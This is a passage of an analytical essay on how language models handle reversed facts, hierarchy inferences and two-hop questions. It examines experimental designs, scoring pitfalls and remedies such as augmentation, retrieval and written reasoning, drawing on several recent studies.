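Lampinen and colleagues also finetuned Gemini on isolated facts with nonsense words ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), but the score on these facts isn't comparable with the score on reversals in the hierarchy. The test gives the model both names and asks it to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp", so the model can answer correctly without recalling the first name from the second.

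### What the options do to the score

The comparison between strong and reduced cues avoids most of these problems because both versions use the same hierarchy, but its weakness is the scoring.

Take an invented model that has learned which branch of the hierarchy an answer belongs to and nothing more. Offered a list of options, it discards those from other branches and guesses among the rest. If $k$ options come from the right branch, its accuracy is $1/k$. This is how it would score on different lists:

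| Options | Options from the right branch | Accuracy of pure guessing | Accuracy of the invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 100% |
| 64 | 1 | 1.6% | 100% |
| 64 | 8 | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| 64 | 64 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The model has the same knowledge in every row and can't invert any of the facts, yet its score ranges from 1.6% to 100% depending on the distractors. A model can therefore score highly through association alone when the cues are strong, and this may even have been easy. When distractors are drawn at random from ten copies of a hierarchy, about nine in ten come from a different copy than the right answer, and a model can reject those by learning which words tend to occur together.

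Now let the model also invert a share $r$ of the facts correctly, and guess within the branch for the others. Its accuracy becomes

$$r + \frac{1 - r}{k}.$$

Increasing the number of options in the right branch from 8 to 64 lowers accuracy from 47.5% to 40.9% when $r = 0.4$, but leaves it at 100% when $r = 1$. Under these simple assumptions, any drop means that some correct answers depended on the branch, and accuracy in the reduced-cue test is close to $r$, the share of facts the model can actually invert.

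Real tests complicate both readings. A score that stays above chance doesn't prove inversion, because choosing options from one branch reduces the associative cues without removing them. One copy of the hierarchy has 110 categories, so if the options all come from a single copy, a branch containing 64 of them makes up more than half of it. That branch could easily include mammals, birds and fish, and a model that associates dogs with fur could still rule out the birds and fish. Options from the corresponding branches of several copies would be even easier to tell apart.

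A drop doesn't prove association either, because similar options are harder for any model with an imprecise memory. A model might invert "dogs are a type of mammal" but store dogs in a blurred form that overlaps with other animals. When it completes "mammals include ...", it can then infer only that the answer is something doglike. That is enough to choose dogs over chairs and hammers, but perhaps not over 63 other animals. The model would be applying the rule in both cases and doing worse with the animals only because its memory is blurred.

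The rephrasing test can measure this effect because it involves no reversal. If close distractors also lower the score on rephrased facts, the blur is responsible. A drop on reversals is evidence of association only to the extent that it exceeds the drop on rephrasings with equally similar options.

The two versions also use different questions, because the researchers chose both the test items and the distractors from the same branch. Some of the drop may therefore come from harder facts. Lampinen and colleagues write of removing the cues from the dataset, but the procedure they describe changes only the questions and the options. The supporting facts remain in the training documents, so the comparison doesn't show how a model would perform if it had not been trained on them. Deleting those facts from the training set would be a more direct test.

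The scores also dropped for a second model, which had the relevant document in its prompt, and this makes the rival explanation harder to dismiss. A model that could properly use the forward fact in its prompt should not have been affected much by the distractors. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that this model hadn't learned to use its prompt well, because the training documents gave it little practice. It may therefore have relied on associations too, but it is equally possible that the closer options were simply harder.

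The drop therefore shows only that success depended partly on how different the options were, which is less than the fourth step of the argument suggests. Association explains this well, but so does inversion with an imprecise memory. The simple reversals dataset favours association, because the same kind of transformer recalled its forward facts there and still failed to invert them. This leaves little reason to think that it inverts facts, even imprecisely, when they form a hierarchy.

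### The category holdouts

The category holdouts provide a second source of evidence because they change what the model is trained on. Suppose the training data includes the facts that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, and the model is tested on whether dogs are warm-blooded. In the syllogism test, the training data also includes other facts about dogs, which are absent in the category holdout. The logical inference is the same, so a model that reliably applied the rule would do about equally well on both. A model that relied on resemblance should do worse on the holdouts, because it has fewer related facts to use.

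Lampinen and colleagues found the holdouts very hard for the finetuned model, as the associative account predicts.

Association could still produce some correct answers on the holdouts. "Dogs are mammals" is a premise of the inference, but it also states something dogs share with cats and horses. If training on it makes the model treat dogs a little more like those animals, the model may extend warm-bloodedness from cats to dogs without using the general statement about mammals. A score slightly above chance on the holdouts would therefore be consistent with either inference or association.

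The score may also be low because the model had few chances to learn the name of a category that appears in only one fact. If the model never properly learned that gruds are abmes, it can't infer anything from that fact, by rule or by association. A fair comparison would repeat the fact until the model recalled it as reliably as its facts about other categories.

The small benefit from putting the documents in the prompt is poor evidence that the held-out inferences are difficult, because the model may not have been able to read everything it needed. For their largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only one in eight documents into the prompt, chosen at random, because very long prompts confused the model and many facts appeared more than once. The hierarchy is presumably one of these datasets. If so, a fact that appears in $m$ documents has a probability of about $1 - (7/8)^m$ of being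 in the prompt, which is 12.5% for one document and 49% for five. The inferences about a held-out category all depend on a single fact about its parent, and if that fact is missing, the model cannot recover it by reasoning.

### When the model has to write the answer

If a model could reverse facts in a hierarchy, it should be able to do so without a list of options. Coda-Forno and colleagues had Gemma-3 4B produce the missing entity itself on the semantic structure benchmark and on two datasets without such a hierarchy, one of them the invented celebrities. After ordinary next-token training, the model scored near 0% on all three, so the hierarchy made no visible difference, even though the model had read most of the other facts in both directions. Training with blanked-out words gave better results.

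This seems to contradict the above-chance result for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Differences in the models and training settings may be part of the reason, but both findings can also be true of a single model.

Suppose a hierarchy contains ten mammals. The training data states nine of them in the form "mammals include cats", and the tenth, dogs, only in the form "dogs are a type of mammal". A purely associative model learns that dogs resemble the other nine. If a multiple-choice test offers dogs alongside three kinds of furniture, the model picks dogs, so it gets a perfect score on such questions. If it has to complete "mammals include ..." without options, it could at best name each of the ten equally often, and so answer "dogs" 10% of the time. In practice it will favour the nine it has seen in that position and almost never answer "dogs", so its score on written answers will be close to 0%.

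Several of its wrong answers would be true, since mammals include cats. They count as errors only if the test accepts just the member held out of training, rather than any member.

Questions that ask for the category don't have this problem. "Eagles are a type of ..." has one obvious answer, and a model that has learned to continue "robins are a type of" with "bird" could produce it because eagles resemble robins. An associative model should therefore be much better at naming the category of a given animal than at naming a particular member of a given category. In Coda-Forno and colleagues' example for this benchmark, the animal is the source and the category is the target, so the reversed question asks for the animal. Both a purely associative link and the absence of any reverse link would produce a score near zero. Such a score does count against a working reversal rule, which would have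 raised the probability of dogs in particular.

Chaudhry and colleagues dealt with the multiple right answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to write out every valid completion. They cut the hierarchy down to seven categories to keep the lists of right answers manageable, and made 50 copies, for 350 categories in total. The model did poorly after ordinary finetuning, and adding inferred statements to the training set wasn't enough to fix this.

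The format may have caused part of the trouble. When Chaudhry and colleagues trained the same models further, rewarding correct and complete lists but allowing no written reasoning, the scores rose considerably. The models may already have learned more than their earlier answers showed. But some of the rewarded questions required inferences, so the models may also have become better at inferring.

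Scores on such lists need some care as well. The headline measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of listed answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that the model lists):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the category "mammals" has five members, four of which are stated in training. A model that lists only those four has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89, although it has inferred nothing. Chaudhry and colleagues point out this possibility and also report recall on the held-out answers alone, which would be 0 here.

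## Reversals with and without another path to the answer

Recall on held-out answers measures whether a model supplied something that the training data never stated, but not how it did so. Chaudhry and colleagues also divided their reversal questions into strict and non-strict. A reversal is strict if a model can reach the answer only by inverting the forward fact, and non-strict if it can also deduce the answer by combining other trained facts.

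An example structure with seven categories, the size used in the experiments, contains animals, mammals, birds, dogs, cats, eagles and robins. Suppose the training data contains "dogs are a type of animal" but not "animals include dogs". If it also contains "animals include mammals" and "mammals include dogs", the reversal is non-strict, because these two sentences imply the missing one. If the training data contains "eagles are a type of bird" but not "birds include eagles", the reversal is strict, because no category between birds and eagles could link them.

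### Chains and resemblances

The other path in a non-strict reversal is a valid deduction, which a model can write out step by step. Association can also lead a model to the answer, without those steps. For example, a model could arrive at "birds include eagles" because eagles resemble robins. That reversal still counts as strict, because the resemblance doesn't imply the answer.

| Missing statement | Chain of other facts | Resemblance to other entities | Inverting the forward fact |
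|---|---|---|---|
| Animals include dogs | possible | possible | possible |
| Birds include eagles | impossible | possible | possible |
| The name that goes with an invented celebrity's description | impossible | impossible | possible |

Chaudhry and colleagues treat strict reversals in the hierarchy as parallel to the celebrity facts. Both rule out deduction as another path to the answer, but only the celebrity facts also rule out resemblance. A correct answer about eagles therefore does not prove that the model inverted a fact. The list format makes this worse, because a model that only named everything similar to a robin would include eagles.

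### Training a model to reason before it answers

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, a skill they learn largely on problems such as mathematics and coding, which differ from recalling a fact. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on trivia-style questions and found that by default the models do not reason as well as they could. Explicitly telling them to think step by step helped, though such models don't need this instruction for mathematics. Ma and Hewitt add that the right reasoning for recall is whatever brings up the memory, and it need not be deductive.

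Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason about facts in its weights. They first finetuned it on 7,140 documents about each of two knowledge bases, mixing in the model's original instruction and reasoning data to preserve its existing skills.

Next, the researchers had a separate Gemini model write examples of good reasoning for ten questions. This teacher model knew the right answers but had to write as if it were discovering them. Its instructions allowed reasoning about France to include "France's most famous landmark is the Eiffel Tower" but not "the Eiffel Tower is a famous landmark in France", because the second sentence is about the tower. The examples were thus based on the assumption that recall works in only one direction. They showed how to work around this by following a chain of facts from the subject of the question or, if that failed, by guessing other entities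 and checking what is known about each. They also contained deliberate mistakes followed by corrections. The researchers discarded any example that ended in a wrong answer and finetuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the rest.

The last stage was reinforcement learning on 974 prompts. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer, received a reward for correctness, and became more likely to produce the kind of reasoning that had earned rewards.

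For comparison, Chaudhry and colleagues used the same base model with ordinary finetuning, with finetuning on an augmented dataset, and with all the documents in its prompt. They also trained both finetuned versions with reinforcement learning, but without written reasoning. This separates the benefit of reasoning from the benefit of being rewarded for complete lists.

The second knowledge base tests whether the benefits carry over to new facts. It has the same structure as the first but different names, and five of its seven categories have a different property. The model was trained on it only in the first stage, and neither augmentation nor reinforcement learning used it. Questions about each knowledge base had their own prefix, so that the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning would not repeat facts from the second one.

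These are the rankings by F1 score:

| Test | First knowledge base | Second knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | Reasoning well ahead of augmentation and about level with documents in the prompt | Reasoning about as good as on the first; augmentation no better than ordinary finetuning |
| Non-strict reversals | Reasoning well ahead of augmentation | Same pattern as for syllogisms |
| Category holdouts that ask about the held-out category | Reasoning well ahead of augmentation | Same pattern as for syllogisms |
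| Strict reversals | Augmentation somewhat ahead of reasoning and ordinary finetuning | Reasoning well ahead of augmentation but far behind documents in the prompt |

Written reasoning helped most where a chain of facts leads to the answer. Chaudhry and colleagues conclude that the model recalls the links one at a time and writes them into its reasoning, where it can read and combine them. On this account, success on a non-strict reversal involves neither association nor inversion, and it never uses the forward fact whose reversal the question was meant to test. A benchmark that mixes strict and non-strict reversals could therefore show a large improvement even if the model has become no better at reversing facts.

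The category holdouts also help with a question left open by the earlier experiments on Gemini 1.5 Flash. That model did badly on them, perhaps because it had barely learned a category that appears in a single fact. Written reasoning can't retrieve a fact that the model never stored, so the improvement here suggests that Gemini 2.5 Flash had stored these facts and lacked only a way of combining them. (The two studies used different models and hierarchies of different sizes, so this doesn't settle what went wrong in the older one.)

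### Answering a reversal by guessing and checking

Chaudhry and colleagues published an example from the celebrity data that bears on how reasoning helps with strict reversals, where no chain leads to the answer. The question describes a "record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken" and asks for the name, which always came before the description in training.

The model starts with Cassidy Hammond, recalls that Hammond designed a floating city, and rejects the name because an architect is not a diver. It moves on to Tessa Montgomery, a hoverboard racer, then to a novelist, an astronaut and so on through more than twenty people. It eventually reaches Dominic Mullins, recalls that Mullins swam with the Kraken, and accepts the name. It then checks several more people, including another free-diver, Theodore Sterling, who reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench but met no Kraken.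 Its final answer is Dominic Mullins.

Every step runs in the trained direction. The model produces a name, recalls the description that follows it, and compares that description with the one in the question, which is easy because both are now in its context. This requires no link from the Kraken to Mullins. The model finds a correct and well-justified answer by searching, without inverting the trained fact.

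The search can fail if the model doesn't generate the right name or incorrectly recalls what someone did. In this example, it attributes the mystery series "Celestial Detective" to two different people, and the discovery of the ancient city of Zanaris to another two. These errors didn't affect the answer because none of the four is a diver, but an error involving the Kraken could have led to the wrong answer.

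A simple calculation shows how much such slips matter. Suppose a model goes through the $N$ names in a dataset in random order, considers at most $n$ of them and stops at the first one that seems to fit. Let $v$ be the probability that it recognises the right person on reaching the name, and $f$ the probability that it mistakenly accepts any given wrong person. Its chance of answering correctly is

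$$P = \frac{v}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-f)^{i-1}.$$

The celebrity dataset has 120 names. A model that considers 30 of them and never makes a mistake would be right 25% of the time. If it wrongly accepts just 2% of the wrong people, that falls to 19%, and going through all 120 names raises it only to 38%. Guessing a single name at random would succeed less than 1% of the time. (Gemini did not stop at the first match in the example, so these numbers are only a rough guide.)

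The reasoning model did clearly better than ordinary finetuning and improved further with repeated attempts, but its accuracy on a single attempt stayed low, and it remained behind the model that had the facts in its prompt. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute this to unreliable checking and to the model's need to think of the right name before it can check it. An earlier study by Allen-Zhu and Li found that written reasoning did not help with such questions at all, so even partial success depends on teaching the model a suitable strategy. Working through a list of names also suits a closed set of 120 people much better than everyone mentioned on the internet.

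In a hierarchy, association could make the search more efficient by suggesting which answers to check first. A model asked to name types of bird might generate animals that resemble robins before it generates dogs, and then confirm each guess by recalling a forward fact such as "eagles are a type of bird". There is little sign that this happened, though. The reasoning model's success rate on a single attempt was about the same for the celebrities as for strict reversals in the second knowledge base. That comparison is loose, because a question about the hierarchy can require a complete list, while a celebrity question has one right answer.

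### Real facts and newer models

Reasoning also narrows the gap between directions for facts that models learned in pretraining. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The answer to a direct question is the entity that comes later in the article, and the answer to a reverse question is the one that comes earlier. For example, Oasis is the answer to a reverse question about which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

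The researchers first checked whether each model had stored the fact by giving it the article's text up to the missing entity. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

These scores are far higher than any for invented celebrities, but the reversals are probably not strict. The web may contain a page about the Boardwalk that mentions Oasis second, and if so, the "reverse" question would only test recall of another trained fact. GPT-5's nine-point gap therefore doesn't measure how often the model inverts a fact.

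Calderon and colleagues go further, arguing that the models link the two entities in both directions and only have trouble recalling the answer in one of them. Their evidence is a multiple-choice version of the test, in which reverse questions were no harder than direct ones and nine of the 13 models even did better on them. But listing the options turns a reversal into forward recall, as in Lin and colleagues' experiments. The model can check Oasis as Gemini checked Dominic Mullins, without having to guess the name first, and it needs no reverse link to do so.

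### When related facts help recall

Reasoning can help with recall even when it contains neither a deduction nor a list of guesses. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with reasoning switched on and off, using questions from SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Most of the questions needed only a single fact. Reasoning improved every model's results on both collections. Questions labelled as needing several steps did not clearly benefit more than simple ones, so breaking a problem into parts is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement.

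Some of the benefit of reasoning does not depend on its content. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, compared with no reasoning. A single "Let me think." helped less. The extra text apparently gives the model more steps of internal computation before answering. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, accuracy fell when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

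To find out whether the content matters too, the researchers extracted the facts the model had recalled in its reasoning and removed any that merely repeated the question or gave away the answer. Then they switched reasoning off and put the remaining facts in the prompt. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. Gekhman and colleagues call this effect factual priming and compare it to spreading activation, a psychological theory that thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier to retrieve.

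In one example, the researchers asked Gemini for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly when the researchers gave it the facts about the first nine kings but not the tenth. When they replaced these facts with meaningless filler, it named the seventh king.

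Priming works like association at answer time in how the facts help. Nine names don't imply a tenth, so they support the answer without proving it, much as shared wings support the conclusion that eagles are birds. But on the associative route, related facts stand in for a statement that the model never learned, while in priming they help the model find a statement that it probably did learn. The list of kings may be an especially simple case, because texts often give the kings in order, and a model that has just read nine of them only has to continue in the trained direction.

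Results from Calderon and colleagues fit this reading. In models designed for reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had stored but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts it had not stored. If related facts often served to construct a plausible answer from scratch, one would expect the second figure to be higher. (A model that hasn't stored a fact may also know less about the subject in general, which would leave it with fewer related facts to work with.)

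For reversals, priming should help only to the extent that training has created some link from the second entity to the first. With real facts, other web pages may have provided that link. With the isolated celebrities, Berglund and colleagues found no sign of one, so related facts have no link to activate and the model has to search.

Priming can also mislead the model. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check the facts in the model's reasoning. When all of them were correct, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time on SimpleQA-Verified and 71.1% on EntityQuestions, compared with 26.4% and 32.2% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. They calculated that keeping only attempts whose facts were all correct would raise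 accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%.

### Writing the reversal into the training data

Augmentation can add reversals to the training data because models can invert a statement in their prompt. Lampinen and colleagues used a language model to expand the training data in two ways. In the local version, the model received one sentence at a time and wrote rephrasings and reversals of it, following examples in the prompt. In the global version, it received the whole training set, focused on one document and wrote down what followed from combining that document with the others. They then finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the original and new text together.

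Augmentation produced large gains. On the celebrity reversals, it raised the score to about the level reached with all the facts in the prompt. It also helped with syllogisms and with isolated facts written in nonsense words. On the semantic structure benchmark, it often scored higher than putting the documents in the prompt, although the category holdouts remained difficult. Answers to rephrased facts that involved no inference improved too.

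None of this shows that the finetuned model can invert a fact. If the expanded data contains "the free-diver who swam with the Kraken is Dominic Mullins", then answering the test question only requires recalling a fact in the forward direction. The model that wrote the new sentences had already inverted the fact, with the original in its prompt. Chaudhry and colleagues (2026) left augmentation out of the celebrity experiment because adding the reversals would put the test answers into the training data. They think such leakage also explains why augmentation did relatively well on strict reversals in their first knowledge base.

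The second knowledge base tests whether reading thousands of reversed statements taught the model a general rule that it could apply to facts it had not seen reversed. On this test, augmentation brought no measurable improvement over ordinary finetuning. The augmented model had learned additional facts about one set of nonsense words, which did not help with another set.

Work on a different remedy points in a similar direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked inside models that had learned to answer reversals through training on sentences with blanked-out words. If such a model stored one fact that it could read in either direction, its internal representations of the forward and reverse statements should be close together. They were far apart, which suggests two separate entries. This is not conclusive, since two sentences that mention the names in opposite orders may look different inside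 a model even if they draw on the same memory. But it would explain why each reversal has to be learned separately. (Ma and colleagues add much simpler statements, which only link a name to itself.)

Augmentation is more practical than the failed transfer suggests, because one can repeat it on each new dataset. But the work grows with the amount of data, and someone has to decide in advance which inferences to write down. A model trained on many reversed sentences may still lack the two-step conclusion that a user asks for.

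### Putting the forward fact back in the prompt

Retrieval makes that decision unnecessary because it happens after the question is asked. The system finds a training document that contains the relevant fact and puts it in the prompt, where the model can invert the fact. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues tested an idealised version called oracle retrieval, in which they used their knowledge of the dataset to ensure that at least one retrieved document was relevant. During both training and testing, they included irrelevant documents as well, for a total of three to seven depending on the task.

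The transformer without retrieval had scored close to zero on the 200 held-out reversals in the simple reversals dataset. The one with retrieval answered them very well, and it also did very well on the codebooks. The benefit came from the content of the relevant documents. When the researchers retrieved only irrelevant ones, the model failed on the held-out reversals and did slightly worse even on forward facts. Giving the model without retrieval a much larger batch of examples at each training step did not help either.

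However, besides the right document in its prompt, the model needed training examples that placed a fact next to its reversal, from which it could learn to invert a statement it had just read. Without them, the model with retrieval reached only about 12% on the held-out reversals and about 6% on the codebooks. Retrieval had repeatedly placed relevant facts in the prompt during training, but this taught the model much less than seeing a fact and its reversal in the same document.

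The semantic structure benchmark lacks clear examples of this kind, which probably explains why retrieval had only a modest advantage there, even with reduced associative cues. A large pretrained model such as Gemini needs such examples less because it can already reverse facts in its prompt.

Using an oracle also leaves out the hardest part of the task, which is finding the right document among millions. This may be fairly easy for a reversal. The sentence "Dominic Mullins swam with the Kraken" contains both names, so an ordinary text search for "Kraken" finds it as easily as a search for "Mullins". Text search is less helpful when the answer depends on two documents, because the second may share no words with the question.

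## Conclusions that combine two trained facts

Suppose one training document mentions that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. If the question is where Russ's spouse was born, a text search for "Russ" finds only the first document. A model that has learned both facts faces a similar difficulty, because the question doesn't include Hay's name, which is needed to find the second fact.

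Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Hay is called the bridge entity because Hay links the two facts. A model allowed to write out its reasoning can start with "Russ is married to Hay", and then it only has to answer a simple question about a name in its context. Without written reasoning, it has to do both steps internally before it begins its answer.

A syllogism also combines two statements through a shared term, but its statements are about categories. "All robins are birds" and "all birds are animals" together imply "all robins are animals".

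Association can look like both kinds of inference. The wording of two premises may suggest a conclusion whether or not it follows. A model may also connect Russ with Showing just because the two names appeared in the same text.

### When the wording suggests the conclusion

Syllogisms use four kinds of statement: "all A are B", "some A are B", "no A are B" and "some A are not B". Each of the two premises can be any of these kinds, and their terms can be ordered in four ways, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 forms. Only 27 of these have a valid conclusion connecting the two outer terms, as Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*.

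The word pattern that Lampinen and colleagues describe, in which "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" make "All X include Z" more likely, amounts to keeping the first word, dropping the shared term and joining what remains. Here is what this recipe produces for four pairs of premises:

| Premises | Conclusion suggested by the wording | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| All robins are birds; all birds are animals | All robins are animals | Yes |
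| All eagles are birds; all robins are birds | All eagles are robins | No |
| Some parrots are pets; some pets are dogs | Some parrots are dogs | No |
| No eagles are dogs; no dogs are birds | No eagles are birds | No |

In twelve of the 64 forms, both premises start with "all", both with "some", or both with "no" (not counting premises of the form "some A are not B"). A conclusion that starts with the same word is valid in only two of these twelve.

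Lampinen and colleagues tested syllogisms without a surrounding knowledge base by writing 69 training examples in nonsense words. Each example names three terms and states two premises, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The test names only the outer terms, yomp and troff, and compares the probabilities of six statements, which use "all", "some" and "no" in both directions. In this example, the correct statement is "All troff are yomp". Gemini 1.5 Flash performed near chance before finetuning, somewhat above chance afterwards, and much better with the examples in its prompt.

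A model can score above chance on this test with very little information. The question supplies both terms, so the model only has to find the right quantifier and direction. If it remembers only that the glon example contained the word "all", it can narrow the six statements down to two. The six statements also don't include "nothing follows", so the test can't detect a model that would draw a conclusion when none follows, such as that some parrots are dogs.

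Wording can mislead a model even when the premises are in its prompt. Eisape and colleagues gave syllogisms to the PaLM 2 models of 2023 and told them to think step by step. The best model reached about 75% on the 27 forms that have a conclusion, compared with roughly 50% for people. But for the other 37 forms, the models almost never gave the right answer, "nothing follows". From "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people wrongly conclude that no artists are chemists, and only 3% of their answers were the valid "some chemists are not artists". PaLM 2 models of every size also did very badly on this form. These models are too old for their results to be a guide to how well current models reason.

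### Two facts about invented people

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) introduced Russ and Hay in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, earlier titled *The Two-Hop Curse*. They invented 693 couples and gave one member of each a birthplace. For 450 couples, the models were trained on both the separate facts and the two-hop question, with and without written reasoning in the answers, so that they could learn to combine such facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts. Each question had 30 phrasings, for a total of 68,580 question-and-answer pairs.

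Balesni and colleagues finetuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these pairs. All four recalled the separate facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning, but scored at chance when they couldn't. The researchers also checked the probability that Llama and Qwen gave the right city, which was about the same as for a city taken from another test question. As with the isolated celebrities, there was no sign of even a faint link, because each name occurs in too few facts for association to help.

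When both facts about a couple appeared in the same training document, however, Llama answered some of the two-hop questions without written reasoning. It also answered some when the researchers skipped the finetuning and put the facts in the prompt, mixed with facts about ten other couples.

Balesni and colleagues count both results as successful composition, but the reason they suggest for why shared documents help doesn't require composition. If "Showing" comes after "Russ" in the same text, next-token training makes Russ directly predictive of Showing. The model can then answer from an association between the two names, without using the marriage or Hay's birthplace. If it does, a later document correcting Hay's birthplace would not change its answer about where Russ's spouse was born.

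The same suspicion applies to the 69 syllogisms, because the two premises of each one always appeared side by side in training.

In the last experiment, the first fact was invented and the second was real. The researchers finetuned Llama on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked it who created her favorite language. Across 17 such small datasets, the model knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored about 64% if it had always combined the facts it knew. It scored roughly 20% when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

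| Where the model learned the two facts | Accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above zero |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above zero |
| One invented, one known from pretraining | About 20% |

Balesni and colleagues regard the 20% as definitive evidence of two-hop reasoning, since no text connects Nadia with Scala's creator, Martin Odersky. That rules out a memorised answer and a direct link between the two names, but the model could still have made two associations in a row. Nadia's name could bring up Scala, and Scala could bring up everything associated with it, including Odersky, who would stand out because the question asks for a person. A question with two plausible answers of the same kind would be harder to answer this way. If the question asked for the capital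 of Nadia's country, and that country were Australia, association alone might produce Sydney instead of Canberra.

### Why a real second fact helps

Balesni and colleagues were surprised that models could combine an invented fact with a real one but not with another invented one. They had already tried two ways to fix this failure.

A transformer processes its input layer by layer, so if it stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, it identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. If facts are stored in random layers, this should prevent the model from answering only about half of the questions. To remove the problem, the researchers trained the marriages into layers 0–12 of Llama and the birthplaces into layers 12–24. The model still failed, and extra training that pushed it to represent Hay internally while it read the question didn't work either.

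The remaining hypothesis is that the model holds Hay in the wrong form. Learning "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches it to produce the name, whereas learning "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond when it reads the name. When the model answers a two-hop question directly, it represents Hay only internally, in the form used to produce the name, and this may not trigger the second fact. Writing the name down solves the problem because the model can then read it.

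Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar result in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch. Their facts link random pairs of symbols, so the model could not exploit similarity between entities. It learned all the individual facts, along with two-hop examples that used only some of them. After long training, it could answer new two-hop questions if the *second* fact had already appeared in two-hop examples; otherwise, accuracy stayed near chance.

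To find out why, Zhang and colleagues examined what each layer does. By layer 5, the model has identified the bridge entity of a two-hop question, and the upper layers must then apply the second relation to it. When the model learns a fact in isolation, however, the lower layers have already found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into output. The upper layers are therefore not trained to apply that fact to an intermediate result. The researchers then made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that the model in effect runs the same four layers twice. This version could also use second facts that it had seen only in isolation.

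If larger models work similarly, this would explain the results with invented people. That is a guess, since the evidence comes from a very small model. Hay's birthplace had never served as a second step, while the creator of Scala may have served as one many times in pretraining. Similar behaviour in larger models would also mean that combining facts without association can still fall well short of a general rule, which would work for any fact the model knows, however it learned that fact.

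### Real facts with the shortcuts removed

Studies that use only real facts avoid the artificial training, but models can use shortcuts to answer their questions. Asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model may answer "Yoko Ono" without identifying John Lennon, because many texts mention her together with the song. Researchers can guard against this by discarding every question whose first and last entities appear together in the training data, but this is hard to do for a full pretraining corpus, and outsiders can't search the training data of closed models at all. Balesni and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that memorised answers explain much, but not all, of the success on real two-hop questions.

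In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" from chains of facts in Wikidata, a public database. They discarded any chain in which two entities that should be connected only through others had a direct link, or in which a later entity appeared in the name of an earlier one. This filter is a weaker substitute for searching the training data, since a film guide might print a director's birth year next to the film's title even if Wikidata has no link between them.

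The open models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, tested with reasoning switched off, answered 37–64% of two-hop questions from memory and at most 12% of questions that needed four or more facts, even though each model knew the individual facts involved. When the prompt contained the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, all three answered every two-hop question correctly. These scores date from October 2026, so recent open models still combine facts given in the prompt more reliably than facts learned in training.

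Another way to remove shortcuts is to link the facts through a number. The post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, from January 2026, uses questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The answer is radon, number 86, and few texts are likely to mention Tesla and radon together. The questions also have so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time.

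GPT-4 got 9.7% of these two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-hop questions, they scored 3.9%, 7% and 34%. Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were given meaningless filler after each question, a count from 1 to 300. Without it, they scored 17% and 46% on two-hop questions. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so the test used a workaround to suppress it and counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. The post estimates a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated Gemini's scores.

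This is the best evidence so far that a model can combine two facts from memory without relying on association. The Tesla question would be hard to answer even through a chain of associations, because Tesla is associated with several numbers, including his years of birth and death, and the model has to pick his age at death. Performance depends on the facts. When the set was restricted to better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%.

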